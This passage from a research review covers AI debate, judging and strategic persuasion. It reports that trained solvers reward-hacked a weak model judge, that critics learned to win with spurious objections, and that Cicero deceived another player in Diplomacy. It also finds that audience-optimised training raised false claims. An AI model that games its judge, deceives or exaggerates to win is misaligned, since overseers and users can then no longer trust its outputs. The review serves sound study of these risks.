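Human judges did best with weighted voting, in which each judge's vote counts in proportion to their confidence. The researchers combined people's answers into group decisions, and the accuracy of those decisions rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. They reused answers from the debate and discussion experiments to form these groups, so the result isn't independent evidence that debate works. Discussing the debate with one another didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

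Majority voting cancels out errors only when judges make different ones. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, will reach the right majority verdict 65% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time. If a certain kind of argument misleads most judges, so that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent judges will be right 35% of the time, and adding more judges will lower that figure further.

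Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win, and that varied juries may reduce the risk. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* offers some support. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. With varied judges, these rates were 18.7% and 25.8%. The reversal was statistically significant only in panels of seven, where discussion among varied judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The varied judges differed in both their models and their assigned personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

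### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In most of these experiments, one debater has to defend a falsehood. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let both debaters say what they believe. One model solves a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Their consultancy condition has no critic. The judge sees the whole problem in both conditions, so the critic has no hidden evidence to reveal.

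They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A judge who accepts everything therefore scores poorly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 points |
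| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing was 7.3 points. Debate had no significant effect in the last two pairings.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by arguing that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking of its own when it had a critic to read.

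The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only five pairings, and the three that benefited also used the most capable models. A later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds a maths task and describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Telling these explanations apart would require more pairings.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This fits Arnesen and colleagues' result, although their judges had to rely on quotations, while these judges could check the whole problem. An agent checking whether its own claim is sound may need to simulate only one good objection.

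### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Training puts more pressure on a judge than choosing among a few drafts, because the debater gets thousands of chances to find what the judge rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes accepted a solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

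Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it had learned to influence the judge in ways unrelated to the maths. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept most of its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers.

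The critic probably helped, though some of the extra stability could come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debates, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower progress along the same path would only delay the peak, so it wouldn't explain why the peak was higher.

The benefit depended on restricting the critic. Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually end with players exploiting the judge unless the designer restricts them. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

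Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar training experiment, on easier maths problems, in which the solver became more accurate while its critic learned to win with spurious objections. The two results are compatible. Suppose a judge scores a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.5, and a misleading critic lowers these scores to 0.4 and 0.1. The judge then rejects both, but the correct one still scores higher, so the solver learns to be correct. This would help little in a trial, where the verdict matters and not just which argument scores higher.

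Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, and told others to make the strongest case against the solution. Both groups came to raise the same petty objections because they had the same reward. The reward could also favour honesty. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction because correct solutions were easier to defend.

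In a separate test, the researchers rewarded critics based on the correct answers. A critic rewarded for judging solutions itself soon became accurate, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. Persuading this judge of the truth was a separate skill from recognizing it, and harder to learn.

### What a selector takes over from its judge

A selector that picks statements by a model judge's preferences also inherits that judge's mistakes, including any tendency to favor invented precedents. Asking the judge to compare drafts doesn't necessarily help. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of rating one.

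Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection on 28 coding, formal-proof and puzzle questions to test whether persuasive answers are also accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model judged them. When solutions to ten coding questions were selected by the judge's score alone, the chosen solutions were more likely to convince the judge but less accurate. On the puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 points, so whether a judge's preferences favor accurate answers can depend on the task.

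The researchers then scored each solution after the judge had also read a critique, a form of lookahead with one simulated reply. On the coding and proof questions, solutions chosen this way convinced the judge less often and were more accurate. Using the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference. Adding a rebuttal helped on coding and puzzles but hurt on proofs, and it brought the total to about 52,500 model calls per question. Giving the solver more time to think matched or beat debate on proofs, but not on coding or puzzles.

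This is the closest evidence that simulating a reply can protect a selector from its judge's errors. But the solver in these experiments can choose its answer, so selection can replace a wrong answer with a right one. A lawyer has to defend the same client throughout, and can simulate replies to find the false claim that the other side is least able to refute.

Suppose a defence lawyer doesn't mind lying about the medical receipts, several of which lack a stamp. The scores below are invented and give the chance that the judge reduces the award.

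| Draft | Before any reply | After the plaintiff's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Several receipts lack a stamp (true) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| None of the receipts has a stamp (false) | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| A hospital clerk admitted faking some receipts (false) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A selector that ignores the reply picks the second draft, which the plaintiff's lawyer refutes with a stamped receipt. Lookahead avoids that mistake but picks the story about the clerk, because nothing in the case file disproves it. It picks the true objection only if the judge discounts unsupported claims, for example by lowering the score for the clerk's story to 0.10. An informed opponent eliminates only the lies that someone can check, so the judge has to guard against the rest.

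The supervision experiments also usually give both sides equally strong debaters. In Khan and colleagues' debates with a model judge, accuracy was 76%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 200 Elo points for the correct side. If the wrong side had the 141-point lead that GPT-4-Turbo with sixteen drafts had over Claude 2.1 with one, the correct side's advantage would shrink to about 59 points, and the judge would be right about 58% of the time. A good method of selecting among drafts could therefore make verdicts less accurate if only one side has one, even when the truth is easier to defend.

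Simulated trials lack several of the conditions that favour the truth. Ye and colleagues' lawyers share one case file with the judge, so they have little hidden evidence to reveal. Siedler's judge is the same model as the lawyers, so it is unlikely to notice errors that they miss. Human judges, or a panel of different models, would help catch those errors. A developer could also run the selector on cases with known answers and increase the number of drafts. If the win rate rises while the judge's accuracy falls, the selector is exploiting the judge.

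## What strategic speech does to cooperation and honesty between agents

A judge who knows that lawyers choose their words for effect will trust those words less, and the same is true between agents. Listeners then discount true statements as well as false ones, so agents that could gain by sharing information may fail to do so. Economists have calculated how much a listener can still learn from a speaker whose aims differ from the listener's.

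### When talk carries information

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a signalling game in which messages don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can check or enforce what the sender says. Economists call this cheap talk.

Suppose the defence lawyer knows what share t of the medical bill is unsupported, where t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The judge wants to cut the award by t, while the lawyer wants a cut of t + b, where b is the lawyer's bias. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the actual cut and the one they wanted. With b = 0.1, a lawyer who knows that 20% of the bill is unsupported wants a 30% cut.

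This lawyer can't credibly report an exact figure. If the judge believed it, the lawyer would add 0.1. A judge who expected that would subtract 0.1, and the lawyer would then add more. A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the lawyer says only whether t is below or above a cutoff c. The judge's best response is the middle of the range, which is c/2 after "below" and (1 + c)/2 after "above". A lawyer whose t is exactly c must find the two cuts equally good, so the cut that lawyer wants has to lie halfway between them:

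c + b = ½ · [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the judge cuts the award by 15% or 65%. The lawyer who wants a 30% cut prefers 15% to 65%, so has no reason to lie. When b is 0.25 or more, the cutoff is zero or less, so the lawyer would always say "above" and the judge learns nothing.

Smaller biases allow more precise statements. Dean's *Cheap Talk* (2017) derives a condition for dividing the range into p intervals, equivalent to 2bp(p − 1) < 1, where b is the bias. A bias of 0.1 allows two intervals, 0.05 allows three and 0.01 allows seven. But there is always another equilibrium in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores the message, even when the two want the same thing.

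The lawyer also suffers from being hard to believe. The judge's average squared error is 0.083 with no information and 0.031 with the cutoff at 0.3. The lawyer's average loss is the judge's plus b², or 0.041 with the cutoff. If the lawyer had to report t exactly, the judge's error would be zero and the lawyer's loss only 0.01. A biased speaker can therefore gain, on average, from being unable to lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also benefits from a binding commitment, though to an investigation designed to win convictions.

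In Aryan's verdict game, the conflict is more extreme, because the prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth is. A judge who understands this can learn only from statements that someone can check or that are harder or riskier to make when they are false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but not lie. Withholding can also be revealing. If the plaintiff's lawyer doesn't produce payment records that the judge knows she has, the judge will suspect that they don't help her case.

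These models assume a listener who understands the speaker's motives and discounts what the speaker says accordingly, but many language models don't listen this way. Khan and colleagues' model judge, for example, usually believed the strongest consultants whether or not they were right. Biased speech mostly wastes information when the listener is sceptical, but it can lead a trusting listener to believe something false.

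### Speaking to be understood and speaking to win

LinguaGame's shared payoff makes a speaker's purpose easier to recognise, but it doesn't make the content more truthful. For example, a listener can easily recognise an accusation of theft even if it is false.

Ye and colleagues include strategic overreach among their court strategies, but the agent chooses between overreach and a well-grounded claim before it drafts anything. The game therefore never compares an honest claim with an exaggerated one.

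Choosing the draft most likely to win favours exaggeration if the judge does. Suppose that one draft in ten exaggerates, that the judge's ratings are normally distributed, and that exaggerated drafts rate one standard deviation higher on average than the others. If a scorer predicts those ratings perfectly and the agent uses the top-scoring draft, the share of exaggerated statements rises with the number of drafts.

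| Drafts per statement | Chosen statements that exaggerate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 16 | 34% |

Nobody has told this agent to exaggerate, and its drafts are no less honest than before. If the judge gave exaggerated statements lower scores instead of higher ones, the same procedure would make the agent more honest. The scores also cover one statement at a time, so they leave out the consequences of being caught. A lawyer who will appear before the same judge in fifty more cases should care about those consequences, but a selector won't account for them unless its designer adds them.

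This contrast is an inference from the scoring rules. Ye and colleagues' annotators rated how well-grounded the arguments were but didn't count false statements. No one appears to have compared how the two kinds of selection affect honesty.

### Training on what an audience prefers

The nearest measurement comes from a training study, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. The model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred, which built the results of best-of-two selection into the model. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience members thought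 of each version.

Training usually made the models more popular. With text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained Llama's 55.9% of the time, and its campaign statements won 54.9% of the time. Qwen's sales pitches barely improved, but its social media posts won 57.5% of the time. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result.

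El and Zou also had GPT-4o check each message against its source material. They had instructed the models to stay truthful. These are the shares of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
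| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't specify a material. In another, a post changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

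Most of the increases are small, however. The best-known figures are a 6.3% rise in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the second case, GPT-4o flagged about 27 of 1,024 Llama pitches instead of 23. The two figures also come from different training methods. One method raised sales by 6.3 points and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while the other raised sales by 5.9 points and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. If each message counts as an independent observation, chance could easily explain any single change in the first four rows of the table. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is too large for chance to explain easily, but Llama's rate fell.

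The reported margins of error come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the models again. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and similar traits. On average, populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19% and 18%, but campaign disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. They conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and on the behaviour measured.

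The audience saw only the two messages, so it couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone, and no rival seller pointed this out. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on other knowledge, may penalise fabrication. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that optimising for an audience's approval can increase false claims when nobody checks them, whereas in a trial the opposing lawyer would have a reason to check.

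### Agents that bargain and vote

Diplomacy players have reasons both to be honest and to lie, because nobody can win without allies but every alliance eventually hinders one of its members. In 2022, Meta's researchers described Cicero, an agent that negotiated with people in an online league and scored more than twice the human average over 40 games. Cicero first planned moves for itself and for the player it was talking to, and a language model then wrote messages to fit those plans. Filters discarded nonsensical messages. One filter also estimated how a message would change the other players' moves and blocked messages likely to weaken Cicero's position.

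Meta's researchers called Cicero largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to, because its messages matched what it planned to do when it sent them. But it planned again after every exchange, so it could later break a promise that had matched its plan. The last filter on Cicero's messages could also block a true statement that would have put it at a disadvantage.

*AI Deception*, a 2023 survey by Peter Park and colleagues, disputed Meta's description of Cicero's honesty. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. A change of plan can't explain this offer, because Cicero had already arranged the attack. Meta's researchers compared each message with Cicero's current plan, while Park and colleagues looked for a pattern of creating false beliefs for gain. By their standard,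 an agent can deceive without being instructed to lie.

Agents may also form alliances without private talks. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had language models make rules for AI dilemmas such as a self-driving car collision. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, justified it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. A winning proposal earned ten points, and a tie or undecided vote earned five points each. Some groups had five copies of one model, and others had ten different open models.

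Hota and Jokinen found that agents voted for themselves and returned favours more often in groups where every agent used the same model than in mixed groups. Llama 2 voted for its own proposal 87% of the time among copies of itself, while most models in mixed groups did so between 15% and 33% of the time. The groups differed in size, though, so the rates expected by chance also differ. The table includes approximate rates for random voting.

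| | Same model | Random, five agents | Mixed models | Random, ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a vote from the previous round | 45% | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| Changed vote between rounds | 43% | 80% | 72% | 90% |

Agents in both same-model and mixed groups returned votes more often than chance would predict, and the same-model groups did so by a wider margin. Hota and Jokinen also report that voting links were more than twice as dense in same-model groups, at 0.25 compared with 0.11, but group size explains this difference. With one vote per agent, five agents can fill 5 of 20 possible links and ten agents can fill 10 of 90, which gives the same two densities. Alliances were about equally stable in both settings, with agents moving into or out of the winning bloc 36% of the time in same-model groups and 39% in mixed ones.

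It is also hard to call self-voting selfish under this scoring system. If five agents all vote for themselves, each earns five points and the group earns 25. A clear win earns the group only ten points, all of which go to the winner. A changed vote doesn't show that an agent betrayed anyone either, since the agents had made no promises to one another.

Persuasive success varied between models. In the mixed groups, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Mixing models therefore seems to reduce mutual endorsement, but it may give more influence to whichever model argues best. Hota and Jokinen didn't assess whether the winning rules were better.

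### How well AI systems persuade people

The largest tests of persuasion use human listeners. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which speakers tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were prompted to rely on information.

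The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, and the researchers paid for about eight hours of their preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

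| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

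The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they wrote more. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Limiting the length and speed of their messages reduced this to about 12 claims and let coached debaters tie with them. Across the groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

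Accuracy seemed to matter little to persuasion. Counting only accurate claims explained 75% of the variation, less than counting all claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). These are associations, since the researchers didn't assign any persuaders to make false claims. But they suggest that readers can't be relied on to punish exaggeration, and if readers don't punish it, selection for winning would favour it.

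When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. They could no longer detect the effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### From persuading people to persuading agents

These results show how one AI system can affect a person who hears no reply from the other side, but not whether one agent can persuade another in the same way. An agent can read 37 claims as quickly as another agent can write them, and with a search tool it could check each one, so making many claims might not help. But it might also work just as well, as it did with Khan and colleagues' model judge. The effect may depend on the listening model, since Cheng and You's listeners differed widely in how easily they changed position.

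Agents could be easier targets than people in one respect, because a seller can rehearse against them more easily. El and Zou describe markets in which a buyer's assistant reads pitches from a seller's agent. A seller who trains on simulated customers would be practising on something very close to the real customer, and could run the same model thousands of times to find out which pitches work on it. On the other hand, the buyer can give an assistant strict rules, such as ignoring any claim without a supporting document.

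In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict between agents with different goals, and from collusion, where agents cooperate against the interests of others. Choosing clear statements should reduce miscoordination, but it does less to reduce conflict, since two lawyers can understand each other perfectly and still exaggerate. It could even help agents collude if they came to understand each other in ways that people can't follow. LinguaGame's penalty for unusual wording offers some protection against this.

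### Rules on manipulation

Developers and regulators disagree about whether persuasion needs separate limits. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That category covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, leaving it to usage policies and rules for model behaviour.

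One argument for separate tests is that audiences don't filter out false claims, so accuracy depends on whoever builds and deploys the system. The researchers who compared AI systems with debaters warn that companies could bias public arguments by choosing which positions their models will defend. Existing safeguards are uneven. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's election data when they tried to train GPT-4o mini on it, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

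One argument against limiting how persuasive agents can be is that persuasion can't be separated from useful work. A lawyer who can't persuade is of little use to a client, and a negotiator has to make the other side want a deal. A persuasive agent can talk people into conspiracy theories or out of them. Cheap and capable advocacy could also help a small charity compete with a wealthy one. A limit on persuasiveness itself would weaken true objections as much as false stories.

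A limit on false claims would avoid much of that problem. In the experiments with debaters, some AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a test of persuasion alone would not reveal this difference. A developer could measure both persuasion and accuracy, and check whether the share of false claims grows as the system drafts more candidates or trains longer on an audience's choices. These checks would not catch a speaker who misleads with true statements, as Cicero could by leaving things out. They would also have to cover conversations between agents, because the European code's definition concerns people's beliefs and behaviour, and a seller's agent could deceive a buyer's assistant without ever speaking to a person.
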